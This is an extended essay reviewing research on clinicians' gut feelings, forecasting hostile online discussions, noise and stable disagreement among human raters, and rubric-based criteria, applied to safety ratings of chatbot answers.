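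The estimate is very rough, though, because it depends on two children. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio is 7.9 to 82, and if the doctors had missed one of those two children, the ratio would have been about half as large. Van den Bruel and colleagues also counted a doctor who was "unsure" about having a gut feeling as having one. Most importantly, they compared the feeling with the doctor's overall impression, not with a checklist. The doctors' feelings held information that was missing from their overall impressions, but a good checklist might have captured it too.

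Researchers could name causes for much of the doctors' gut feeling. Doctors were far more likely to have it when a parent said the illness was different from earlier ones, or when the child didn't laugh, had lost weight or had had convulsions. But the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor with an inexplicable gut feeling examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague, and tell the parents what to watch for. This advice is close to the view that intuition should raise concerns for something else to settle.

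A gut feeling can also be an item on a checklist. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a written rule for family doctors with four warning signs: the doctor's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged between one and two and a half. The rule detects 97% of serious infections and clears 87% of the other children. A rubric for chatbot answers could likewise include "the rater is uneasy" as one criterion, but deciding how much weight to give it would require data on harm.

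### When written signs account for the feeling

A larger study in England produced evidence against gut feeling. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018) analysed the records of more than 8,000 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. After examining each child, a doctor or nurse answered yes or no to the statement "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". They answered yes for 20% of the children. Within 30 days, hospitals had admitted 1.8% of those children and 0.7% of the rest.

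The odds of admission were about two and a half times as high for children who had prompted a gut feeling (odds ratio 2.47). When the researchers adjusted for other features linked to admission, including age, asthma, vomiting and temperature, the ratio fell to 1.11, where 1 means no association. Adjusting for wheeze and chest recession, in which the skin around the ribs sinks in as a child breathes, was enough to make the association statistically insignificant.

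The feeling therefore predicted admission but added no detectable information beyond the signs clinicians had already recorded on the form, as defenders of guidelines would expect. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that clinicians were using gut feeling in place of those signs, and that it is better to check the signs directly when possible. But someone with no list of signs, or an incomplete one, might still benefit from paying attention to the feeling. Guidelines for a new chatbot are probably much less complete than a doctor's knowledge of childhood breathing problems, so a rater's unease could add more to them than a clinician's did here.

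Most of these gut feelings also had an explanation. Clinicians had heard crackles in the chests of more than half the children they felt worried about, compared with about a tenth of the others. To get closer to the Flemish definition, Turnbull and colleagues looked separately at gut feelings about children whose illness the clinician had scored as mild. Among these 242 children, the feeling showed no clear association with admission, even before adjustment (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 4.13). The interval is wide, but even its upper end is far below the effect in Flanders, where the researchers counted only confirmed serious infections.

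Treatment may have made clinicians' gut feelings look less accurate than they were. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others, and the drugs may have kept some children out of hospital. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that they did, because other research found that antibiotics didn't reduce admissions for such infections. A study of content moderation would have the same problem, because a post can no longer hurt anyone once a moderator removes it, so a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

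### Experienced and inexperienced doctors

If intuition comes from practice, experienced people should have better gut feelings. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, tested this on 162 feverish children, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection, in the emergency department of a children's hospital in Riga. Some of the doctors were certified paediatricians and others were residents still training in the specialty.

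| | Certified paediatricians | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a serious infection who prompted a gut feeling | 9 of 23 | 14 of 23 |
| Other children who prompted a gut feeling | 5 of 62 | 14 of 54 |
| Gut feelings that were right | 9 of 14 (64%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The senior doctors' feelings were more informative, mainly because these doctors raised fewer false alarms, though they also missed more of the infections. The confidence intervals for the two likelihood ratios overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. In this sample, 28% of the children were seriously ill, partly because the department sent its mildest cases elsewhere, so both groups were right far more often than the doctors in Flanders.

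Other studies give mixed results on the effect of experience. In Flanders, doctors with more years of practice had gut feelings less often, and their feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that these doctors had learned to consciously assess the features that prompt gut feelings. In England, more experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why years of practice alone may not help. In a University of Oxford article on the Flemish study, Van den Bruel says that vaccination has made serious infections so rare that doctors now have less experience of them.

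The Riga study supports trusting experienced doctors a little more, but provides almost no evidence about unexplained feelings. In 21 of the 23 cases where a gut feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a recognized warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing.

A later study from the same hospital tested more directly whether doctors' feelings improve predictions based on clinical signs. In *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*, Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022) built one formula from clinical signs alone and another that could also use doctors' feelings, then tried both on 188 children at six other hospitals. They compared the formulas by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a formula gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child with a serious infection than to one without. Guessing would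 score 0.5. The formula based on signs alone scored 0.692 and the one with feelings scored 0.752, a statistically significant improvement. At the cut-offs the researchers chose, the second formula missed 21 serious infections instead of 25, without raising more false alarms.

The second formula included both a gut feeling that something was wrong and a "sense of reassurance" that the illness was mild. Reassurance seems to have been more useful. In the researchers' points score based on the formula, it took off three points, while a gut feeling added only one. In the 2019 study, too, only 2 of the 46 children whose doctors felt reassured had a serious infection. A company might therefore learn more by asking raters whether they feel confident that an answer is fine than by asking only whether something feels wrong.

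Doctors hadn't recorded their gut feelings in time for 161 of the 517 children enrolled to build the formulas, and those children may have differed from the rest. The two studies recruited in the same department over overlapping periods, so they may share patients.

Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020) reviewed the factors that affect when seriously ill children reach hospital, and called for "a mandate to attend to 'gut feeling'". Their review covered only 12 studies, including the Flanders study and the first Riga study. But such a mandate could be sensible even if only 4% of gut feelings are right, because some infections kill children quickly and it is worth examining 22 healthy children again to find one who is in danger.

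### Guessing which discussions will turn hostile

Reading an online discussion is closer to a rater's work than examining a child is. For *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Zhang, Chang and colleagues collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors that all began politely. Half ended in a personal attack by one of the two people who had started the discussion. The researchers paired each of these with a discussion from the same page that stayed civil, so that the topic would be little help in predicting an attack.

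For 100 of the pairs, volunteers read only the first comment and the first reply and guessed which discussion would end in an attack. The majority guess of three volunteers was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' best formula, which combined politeness cues with a toxicity score from existing software, was right 64.9% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the volunteers' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 81% given sampling error alone, so their lead over the formula is uncertain.

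Software and paid raters had already screened out discussions with rude, insulting or disrespectful openings. The volunteers therefore told apart openings that a written civility rule would have treated alike, much as the Flemish doctors distinguished among children they had judged not seriously ill. But nobody asked the volunteers whether they felt uneasy or could explain their guesses, so the result concerns people's ability to predict trouble in general.

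Zhang and colleagues also put some of the cues into words. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common before attacks, while greetings, thanks and hedges such as "it seems" were more common in discussions that stayed civil. A formula using only such cues was right on 80% of the pairs that the volunteers judged correctly. A guideline writer could have used these findings, though a rule against beginning sentences with "you" would catch many harmless comments.

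Later research used a harder task, in which a person or model reads a discussion one comment at a time and has to warn of an attack before it happens. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers did this with discussions from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. Half of the discussions ended with a comment that moderators had removed for being rude or hostile. After each discussion, the volunteers learned whether they had been right, the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

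Each volunteer judged ten discussions in each of two main rounds. In the first round, the group correctly predicted 22 of 45 attacks and raised 11 false alarms about the 45 discussions that stayed civil. In the second, it predicted 25 attacks and raised 7 false alarms, so accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. This fits the idea that feedback improves intuition. But the gain is 7 more correct judgments out of 90, and no comparison group played without feedback, so it may reflect luck or familiarity with the game.

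The model in the comparison was about as accurate overall as the volunteers in their second round, but it raised false alarms on 36% of the civil discussions, compared with 16% for the volunteers. The volunteers seem to have held back when they sensed that a quarrel was about to cool down. Kim and colleagues then turned this intuition into a procedure for the model. Before raising an alarm, the model generated ten possible next replies, and it waited if at least eight of them suggested that the discussion would calm down. Across the full test set, this cut false alarms from 34% to 27% without changing overall accuracy, but the model also predicted fewer of the attacks (68% instead of 76%).

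That model, Gemma 2 9B, had scored 71% on the same task in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* by Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), the highest accuracy of the 13 models tested. This can't be compared directly with the 64.9% from 2018, because the earlier task involved choosing between two openings. Larger models of that period could also predict too many attacks. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o predicted an attack in 73.6% of discussions when only half ended in one. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so people may no longer raise fewer false alarms than models do.

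In all of these experiments, half the discussions turned hostile, which made the guesses look more useful than they would be in practice. If one discussion in 100 ended in an attack and people performed as well as Kim's volunteers did in their second round, only about 3.5% of alarms would be correct, close to the figure for gut feelings in Flanders.

### From medicine to moral judgment

The medical results apply best to harms that people can observe independently of the rating, such as an injury after a chatbot gave dangerous advice. For these harms, the evidence makes it plausible that unease is somewhat predictive, and that it becomes less so as the written criteria improve. But a reply can also be wrong without injuring anyone, for example by telling a comforting lie or degrading a group of people. In such cases there is no equivalent of a hospital record to check the rater's unease against,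 so people who disagree about whether the reply was wrong would also disagree about whether the unease was correct.

Doctors also have more information than raters. In Flanders, one of the strongest influences on a doctor's gut feeling was the worry of a parent, who knew what the child was normally like. A rater has only a text, and nobody can tell her whether the user is behaving unusually.

Raters do know what chatbot answers are normally like, and Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that a doctor's gut feeling depends more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the dangerous disease. A rater who has read thousands of ordinary answers may therefore notice an odd one even if nobody has told her which answers did harm. But an odd answer may be harmless, like the pictures with distorted faces that made Google's raters uneasy. And a harmful habit that every chatbot shares,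 such as flattery, may come to feel normal and stop causing unease.

Prejudice is probably a bigger problem for moral reactions than for clinical ones. Turnbull and colleagues found no evidence that clinicians' gut feelings depended on a child's ethnicity or on how poor the neighbourhood was, whereas raters' judgments of offensive language varied with the dialect of the post. The medical studies may therefore make intuition look better than it would be in work where people react to how others speak or live.

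Harm from chatbot answers may also be much rarer than serious infection. Suppose that one in 10,000 answers that pass the guidelines is harmful. If raters' unease were as informative as gut feelings in Flanders, with a likelihood ratio of 25.5, about one flag in 390 would be correct. With the overall ratio of 3.1 from the first study in Riga, about one in 3,200 would be. A quick second look at each flagged answer might still be worthwhile at one in 390 if the harm was grave, but it would be hard to justify at one in 3,200.

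A direct study would also be expensive because harmful answers are rare. The Flemish researchers needed 3,369 children to find six missed infections. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, a company would need to collect about 60,000 answers, and learn what happened to the people who received them, to find six harmful ones.

A company could run a cheaper test modeled on the Wikipedia study. It would take replies that had passed the guidelines and pair each one that preceded a confirmed harm with one that answered a similar request but led to no known harm. Raters who didn't know the outcomes would then say which reply in each pair made them more uneasy. If they picked the harmful one clearly more than half the time, their unease would carry some information about harm, although the experiment wouldn't show how many false alarms they would raise in ordinary work. The company could also tell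 half of the raters the correct answer after each pair and see whether they improved more than the others.

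## When raters disagree, is it error or information?

Companies seldom learn which chatbot answers hurt someone, but they can easily see which ones their raters disagree about. Suppose three of ten raters flag an answer as unsafe. A majority vote discards their flags whether they clicked carelessly or hold a settled view that the other seven reject.

### Asking the same raters twice

The company can show all ten raters the answer again a few weeks later. Suppose no rater has a settled view, and each has a 30% chance of flagging the answer every time she sees it. Her chance of flagging it twice is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so we should expect about one of the ten to do so. If instead three raters are settled on flagging it and the other seven are equally settled on not flagging it, three will flag it twice.

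| Expected number of raters who | Everyone flags at random | Three hold a settled view |
|---|---|---|
| Flag it the first time | 3 | 3 |
| Flag it the second time | 3 | 3 |
| Flag it both times | 0.9 | 3 |
| Change their answer | 4.2 | 0 |

A company that only counts flags can't tell these cases apart, because the total is the same. One answer is also weak evidence, since raters who flag at random produce three or more double flags about 5% of the time. The company would have to repeat the exercise with many answers, and wait long enough between rounds for raters to forget their earlier ratings.

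Most raters probably fall between these extremes. Let $p$ and $q$ be two raters' chances of flagging a particular answer. Then

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

The left side is how often the two raters disagree with each other. The fraction on the right measures noise: it is how often a rater contradicts herself, averaged over the two. The last term measures stable disagreement, because it depends on the difference between their tendencies. So a company can find how much stable disagreement there is by subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves from the rate at which different raters disagree.

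Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked bilingual raters to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then to label the same texts again two to eight weeks later. The 22 raters who passed every attention check contradicted their own earlier label 25.5% of the time, and two different raters disagreed 35.8% of the time. By the subtraction above, only about 10 percentage points of the disagreement between raters were stable, and noise accounted for the rest, roughly 70% of the total.

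One rater repeated only 20% of the earlier labels, well below the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the rater mixed up the two options, whose order the researchers had varied. Without that rater, the average would be about 77%.

In a second experiment with similar results, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023, *Consistency is Key*) had 16 raters repeat four tasks after two weeks. On offensive language, raters agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3% of the time, so noise made up about 80% of the disagreement. The researchers had picked texts that earlier raters had disagreed about, which probably made people look less consistent than they usually are. But raters were also inconsistent on tasks with no moral content, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

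Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain why raters disagree by measuring how often they agreed with each other and with themselves. If raters are consistent but differ from each other, the question is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the text may be ambiguous or the raters careless. To check this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.26 for offensive language), so the check may have failed because they couldn't classify the texts reliably. Few other researchers have collected the necessary data. A search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

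A majority vote removes much of the noise. In the hate speech experiment, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of texts. But voting works well only when raters disagree by accident.

### How stable are moral judgments?

People may be more consistent when they take a moral choice seriously. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each participant judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognize them.

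When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals hardly ever changed their minds. In the second study, the 82 participants made their usual choice on these pairs at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, participants in the two studies departed from their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. Misclicks don't explain this, because the second study asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Participants were less consistent on the pairs they found difficult.

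Boerstler and colleagues also cite research in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. Those who reversed a verdict once were more likely to do so again a week later. Most reversals came from people who didn't report changing their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas, so better reasons probably weren't the main cause.

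A rater's unexplained unease is hard to rely on because she is likely to feel it about difficult answers, where moral judgments are least stable. Her unease about a single answer on a single day is therefore weak evidence of what she would feel a week later.

### Separating settled views from slips

Asking every rater about every answer several times would be very expensive. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate raters' settled views from fewer repeated questions. They define a rater's primary label as the one she would give most often if she judged the same item many times without remembering her earlier answers. They call any other label a flip.

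Let $f$ be the chance of a flip. A rater who labels an item twice contradicts herself if exactly one of the two labels is a flip, so the rate of self-contradiction is $r = 2f(1-f)$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

In the hate speech experiment, $r$ was 25.5%, so $f$ is 15%, which is close to the rate at which people departed from their usual choice about kidneys.

The next step is to correct the share of raters who flagged an item. If there are two possible labels and a share $p$ of raters chose "unsafe", the estimated share whose primary label is "unsafe" is

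$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}$$

Three of ten raters flagged the answer, so $p$ is 0.3. If raters never flip, $p^*$ is also 0.3, and all three flags reflect settled views. If they flip 30% of the time, $p^*$ is zero, and all three flags were slips. Gordon and colleagues estimated an average flip rate of 12.2% for a large collection of online comments. At that rate, $p^*$ is about 0.24.

That collection contains 1.8 million comments, each labelled as toxic or not by four to ten people, and includes about 100,000 repeated judgments. The best published program trained on the majority labels had an area under the curve of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A similar program scored 0.73 against raters' estimated primary labels. Even a program that always predicted the majority label would have identified only 49% of the cases in which an individual rater's primary label was "toxic".

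Much disagreement therefore remained after the correction, whereas noise accounted for most of the disagreement in the two smaller experiments. Some of what remained may be noise that the correction missed. For 577 comments, at least one person had given three or more judgments, so the researchers could see that person's usual label directly. Their method closed only about a third of the gap between the raw labels and the usual ones, as measured by the area under the curve. Noise and stable disagreement both seem common, and the balance between them probably depends on the task.

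Treating every flip as an error can also discard information. Gordon and colleagues point out that a rater who changes her answer may have focused on a different part of the text, and might accept either label. Suppose each rater feels uneasy about harmless answers 10% of the time and about manipulative ones 30% of the time. No rater's primary label is ever "uneasy", so the method would treat all these reactions as slips. Yet out of ten raters, about three would flag a manipulative answer and about one would flag a harmless answer, which helps distinguish the two.

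Asking raters again therefore shows whether they differ from each other, but not whether the answer is unusual. To find that out, the company has to compare the number of flags the answer receives with the number other answers receive. A weak reaction that comes and goes can still help identify bad answers if enough raters share it.

Another approach is to ask raters to explain their labels and then judge whether the explanations hold up. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues do this in *VariErr NLI*, counting a label as legitimate variation if the reason for it is valid and as an error if it isn't. This works well enough for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But it can't be used for unexplained unease, since a rater who has no reason to offer would fail the test even if she had noticed a real danger.

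### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers think it is a mistake to reduce stable disagreement to a single label. They argue that certain questions have more than one reasonable answer and that datasets should preserve those answers, an approach called perspectivism. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an influential early case for this in 2015. According to Raumanns and colleagues, Aroyo and Welty proposed recording each label as a distribution of interpretations. An answer that three of ten raters flagged would be recorded as "30% unsafe", so a developer could see that raters disagreed about it.

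*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) adds that disagreement can come from the rater, the text or the context, and calls attempts to minimize it "a gross oversimplification". The practical argument for preserving disagreement is that a model trained only on majority labels learns to be equally confident about unanimous and narrow verdicts. Raumanns and colleagues cite evidence that models can perform better when developers preserve it.

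In their 2023 paper *When the Majority is Wrong*, Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein argued more specifically that when a post insults a small group, a majority vote mostly records what outsiders think, because few of the raters will belong to that group. If 5% of raters belong to the group and five raters judge each post, about 77% of posts will have no rater from the group. They built a model that predicts how members of the targeted group would rate a post, so that developers could use those predictions instead of the majority's view.

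Perspectivism is most convincing when a question is about how people react. Muslim raters' reactions, for example, are direct evidence about whether a joke will hurt Muslim users. But a stable minority of raters who think a drug dose is safe may just be wrong.

### Ratings from large and varied groups

Researchers need many raters per item to study such differences. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents 1,340 conversations between people and a chatbot, with safety ratings from a diverse group of raters. The larger of its two parts has 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. According to *SimBench* (2025), which uses the same data, 173 raters from the United States and India judged these conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question.

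For one question, raters read a list of harms, including violence, bias and false claims, then said whether the chatbot's last reply seemed unsafe for any reason, answering yes, no or unsure. Because they could say yes without naming the problem, they could report unexplained unease more easily than on a checklist. In one conversation, a person said they were fine and the chatbot replied that they didn't have to talk to it if they didn't want to. The reply doesn't fit any of the listed harms very well, but some people might find it cold.

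Having 72 responses makes it possible to measure the size of a minority quite accurately, but *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work. One clue is whether disagreement follows group lines, since careless clicks should be spread fairly evenly across groups. Researchers check this with the group association index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

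*GRASP* (2023) calculated an index that compares how much members of a group agree with each other and how much they agree with outsiders. A value of 1 means no difference. For the 350 conversations in the smaller part of DICES, the summary figures were 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender and 1.14 for race or ethnicity. The figure rose to 1.26 when gender was combined with race or ethnicity, with white men as the distinctive group.

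Research on pictures found a similar pattern. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), agreement was 0.257 among Black raters and 0.230 between Black raters and everyone else, where 1 would be perfect, giving an index of 1.12. No other broad group had an index above 1.07, and a few were slightly below 1. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found an index of 1.03 for Generation Z raters overall and 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters.

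These results partly support perspectivists. Groups differ, and broad categories can hide the differences. But agreement within groups is also low, so most of the disagreement is between members of the same group. If a company recruited one rater to represent each group, it would mostly record those raters' personal views, along with some noise.

### Care, purity and culture

Some of the stable differences come from people's moral concerns. In a 2024 study, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found various texts, and measured how much each person cared about different moral values. What people found offensive differed considerably between parts of the world, and concerns about care (protecting others from suffering) and purity statistically explained some of these differences.

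For example, people in one region may care more about purity than people in another, and people who care more about purity may rate crude jokes as more offensive. Region would then affect the ratings partly through people's values. This kind of analysis can't show that the values cause the ratings, because religion or upbringing might influence both.

If the explanation is right, though, much of the disagreement may not be about consequences. Two raters can agree that a crude joke won't upset or endanger anyone and still disagree about whether it is offensive, because only one objects to indecency. A disagreement about care is more likely to involve harm, but even then one rater may just give more weight to an effect they both expect.

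### Harm that outsiders miss and harm that only outsiders see

If members of a targeted group notice harm that others overlook, they should flag more posts about their own group than outsiders do. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ModelCitizens*. They recruited 828 American raters to judge machine-written posts about eight groups. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. Including the posts they later placed in short conversations, the collection has 6,822 items.

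Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the items. Suvarna and colleagues distinguish missed harm, where members considered a post toxic and outsiders didn't, from amplified harm, where outsiders considered it toxic and members didn't. The direction depended on the group:

| Group the post was about | More common kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Asian people | Missed harm |
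| Black people | Amplified harm |
| Jewish people | Amplified harm |
| LGBTQ+ people | Amplified harm |
| Women | Amplified harm |
| Latino people | Roughly balanced |
| Mexican people | Roughly balanced |
| Muslims | Roughly balanced |

Overall, outsiders called more posts toxic than members did. The total disagreement rate was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Placing posts in a conversation reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

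The results are a problem for a company that plans to treat every flag as a warning. For four of the eight groups, the company would mostly be following outsiders who objected to posts that members found acceptable. It might, for instance, remove a joke that LGBTQ+ people make about themselves. In this study, listening to members often led to the opposite verdict from listening to whoever was most uneasy.

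Some of the 27.5% must be noise. Suppose everyone, member or outsider, has a 30% chance of calling a certain post toxic. Two panels of three people who vote by majority will then reach different verdicts about 34% of the time, even though the groups don't differ. Panels will agree much more often on clear cases, so noise probably explains only part of the overall figure. Noise also can't easily explain why the direction of disagreement differs between groups. A second panel of outsiders for each post would have shown how much disagreement to expect by chance.

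Suvarna and colleagues treated members' labels as correct, so the study can't show that members were right. Measured against those labels, a model trained on members' labels was 75.2% accurate, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels. A third model, trained on both groups' combined votes, scored 74.9%, which is only about two fewer correct answers than the first model on a test set of 669 items.

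The members also weren't typical of their groups, since 90% of the Jewish raters, for example, were men. But the question was whether a post would be toxic to the group, and people usually know more about what hurts them than strangers do. That is a good reason to give members' labels more weight, though not to treat them as final.

### Raters who use the scale differently

Raters can disagree consistently even when they see the same problem. One may give a 4 only to the worst answers, while another gives it to anything she dislikes. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) developed two measures to separate how raters use a scale from how they respond to severity. In their model, every item has a true severity that nobody can observe directly. Each rater perceives it in her own way and turns that perception into a score.

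The first measure tests whether a rater's higher scores mean more. Among the items she scored 3, a larger share should be harmful than among those she scored 2, and so on up the scale. The second tests whether she tells harmful items from harmless ones:

$$\sum_{s} P(\text{score below } s \mid \text{harmless}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{harmful})$$

We can measure how well a rater distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones by the chance that she gives a higher score to a randomly chosen harmful item than to a randomly chosen harmless one. A cautious rater who gives every harmful item a 2 and every harmless item a 1 gets a perfect result, even if the scale goes up to 4. Averaging her scores with everyone else's would make her look unconcerned about harm, even though she recognizes it every time.

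To calculate the measures, the company needs to know which items are harmful. Mishra and colleagues use either the verdicts of trained raters who follow guidelines or the scores of other members of the public, and stress that the results depend on this choice. The measures could help a company find raters who pay attention to severity, but under either option, a rater would get no credit for noticing a harm that the guidelines omit and everyone else overlooks.

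### Different values or better detection?

The strongest objection to treating a stable minority as an early warning is that its members may have different values. Suppose a chatbot gives an unmarried 17-year-old accurate advice about contraception. Three of ten raters flag the answer because they think sex outside marriage is wrong, and they flag it again a month later. All ten agree that the advice is accurate and will probably prevent a pregnancy, so the three haven't detected anything that the others missed. In another case, three raters might flag a reply because they recognize a phrase that extremists use as a coded insult, and the pattern of flags would be the same.

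A perspectivist can answer that the first three flags are still informative, because they show that some users will object to the answer. A company that operates in many countries has good reason to want to know this. But those objections don't show that the answer harms anyone or that the company should change it. Preserving every stable view would also preserve stable prejudices, such as judging African American English offensive. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) treats such normative questions as a challenge for perspectivism.

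One way to tell the cases apart is to give the majority the information the minority has. If someone explains the coded insult to the other seven raters, most of them will probably flag the reply too. Explaining the religious objection to contraception would probably change few minds, because the others already know about it and don't share it. People sometimes agree out of politeness, so the company should collect the second ratings privately. The test also works only if the dissenters can say what they noticed.

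When they can't, the company could compare outcomes for users. It would match answers that a stable minority flagged with similar answers that nobody flagged, then count the harmful outcomes in each set. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as harm. Complaints would be a poor measure in the contraception case, because they would come mainly from people who share the minority's values. Medical injuries or financial losses would be better measures, since hardly anyone disputes that these are bad.

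The harm of insults and humiliation is partly how they make people feel, so the company could test whether raters can predict those feelings. It would ask group members and outsiders to guess how a new sample of members will react to each post, then compare their guesses with the actual reactions. If members predict more accurately, they know something that outsiders don't. If both predict equally well but members still give different ratings, the two groups probably disagree about how much those reactions should matter.

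## What is lost when a judgment is split into written criteria?

A rater who says "this answer is bad" may be reacting to anything in it. When a company splits that judgment into criteria, the rater answers several narrower questions and a formula combines the replies into a verdict. If that verdict differs from the rater's overall judgment, the criteria may have left out a problem the rater noticed or a reason to be lenient, or they may have removed a mistake the rater made.

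### Describing an item and judging it

Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar, contain a lot of fried food, or lack a full serving of fruit and vegetables. It could ask people whether a meal breaks the rule, or it could ask only whether the meal has each of the three features and treat any "yes" as a violation. Logically, the two methods should give the same result.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether they do. They invented four codes of this kind, for school meals, clothes in an office or school, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each code listed three features and came with 2,000 pictures or comments to judge. For every item, 20 people answered questions about these features without seeing the code. Another 20 read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified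 their verdict.

The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap was often wider for borderline items. When people answering the feature questions disagreed about a meal, the two groups' labels differed significantly about 63% of the time.

Part of such a gap can arise because each added question is another chance for a mistaken "yes". If a rater wrongly reports each of three features 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of harmless items will get at least one "yes" (1 − 0.95³). But this can't explain the whole gap, because the feature group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the other group.

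Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. They told a third group what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office, and the gap remained. It made no significant difference whether they asked about breaking the rule or complying with it, or whether the verdict came before the features. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule was broken. Calling a skirt short harms nobody, but saying its wearer broke the dress code could get her into trouble, so people may want stronger evidence.

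A company that has raters tick features and then computes the verdict may therefore punish more people than the raters would have chosen to. Models trained on the feature labels also called too many items violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as they would have from losing at least half of their training data.

Both groups worked from written text, and nobody in either group could object to a meal for a reason outside the rule, so the experiment did not test gut feeling against guidelines. Balagopalan and colleagues also note that even the guideline group in the earlier hate speech experiment was describing posts, since nobody asked those raters whether a post broke a platform's policy.

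The experiment also doesn't show that the lenient verdicts were better. The researchers treat direct verdicts as the target because they want machines to judge as people do, but they leave open whether it is wiser to settle the facts before judging. The answer may depend on whom leniency protects. For a borderline comment, that is the person who posted it, but for a chatbot's borderline answer, it is mostly the company that made the chatbot.

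### Judging with reasons in mind

Criteria also direct a rater's attention to qualities that someone could put into words. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that this can make judgments worse. They had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for Consumer Reports. Students who simply rated the jams agreed moderately well with the experts (an average correlation of about 0.55). The correlation was about 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose the university courses that earlier students had rated highly.

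Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down reasons that come to mind easily and sound sensible, then change their ratings to match. A student might mention a jam's texture because it is easy to describe, even if it had little effect on how much she enjoyed the jam.

Later researchers found similar effects with other tasks. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked basketball fans to predict the results of games, and those who analysed their reasons did worse. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating uncertain quantities. So the effect seems to depend on the task. The jam experiment had only about 50 participants, and there seems to be no large preregistered replication. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people and found no support for a related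 but separate claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought.

None of these experiments concerned moral judgments, and the tasters whose ranking served as the standard for the jams had scored a list of sensory qualities. The result is therefore stronger evidence against making untrained people invent reasons on the spot than against giving trained people a good list. The students' task was closer to writing a justification for every label than to working through a tested rubric.

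### How criteria become a reward

The simplest reward is the share of criteria that an answer passes, but many rubrics give criteria different weights and include faults as well as merits. As before, $v_i$ is 1 if the answer has the property that criterion $i$ describes and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight, which is now negative for a fault. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i v_i + \sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|(1-v_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

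An answer earns points for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, and the denominator keeps the total between 0 and 1.

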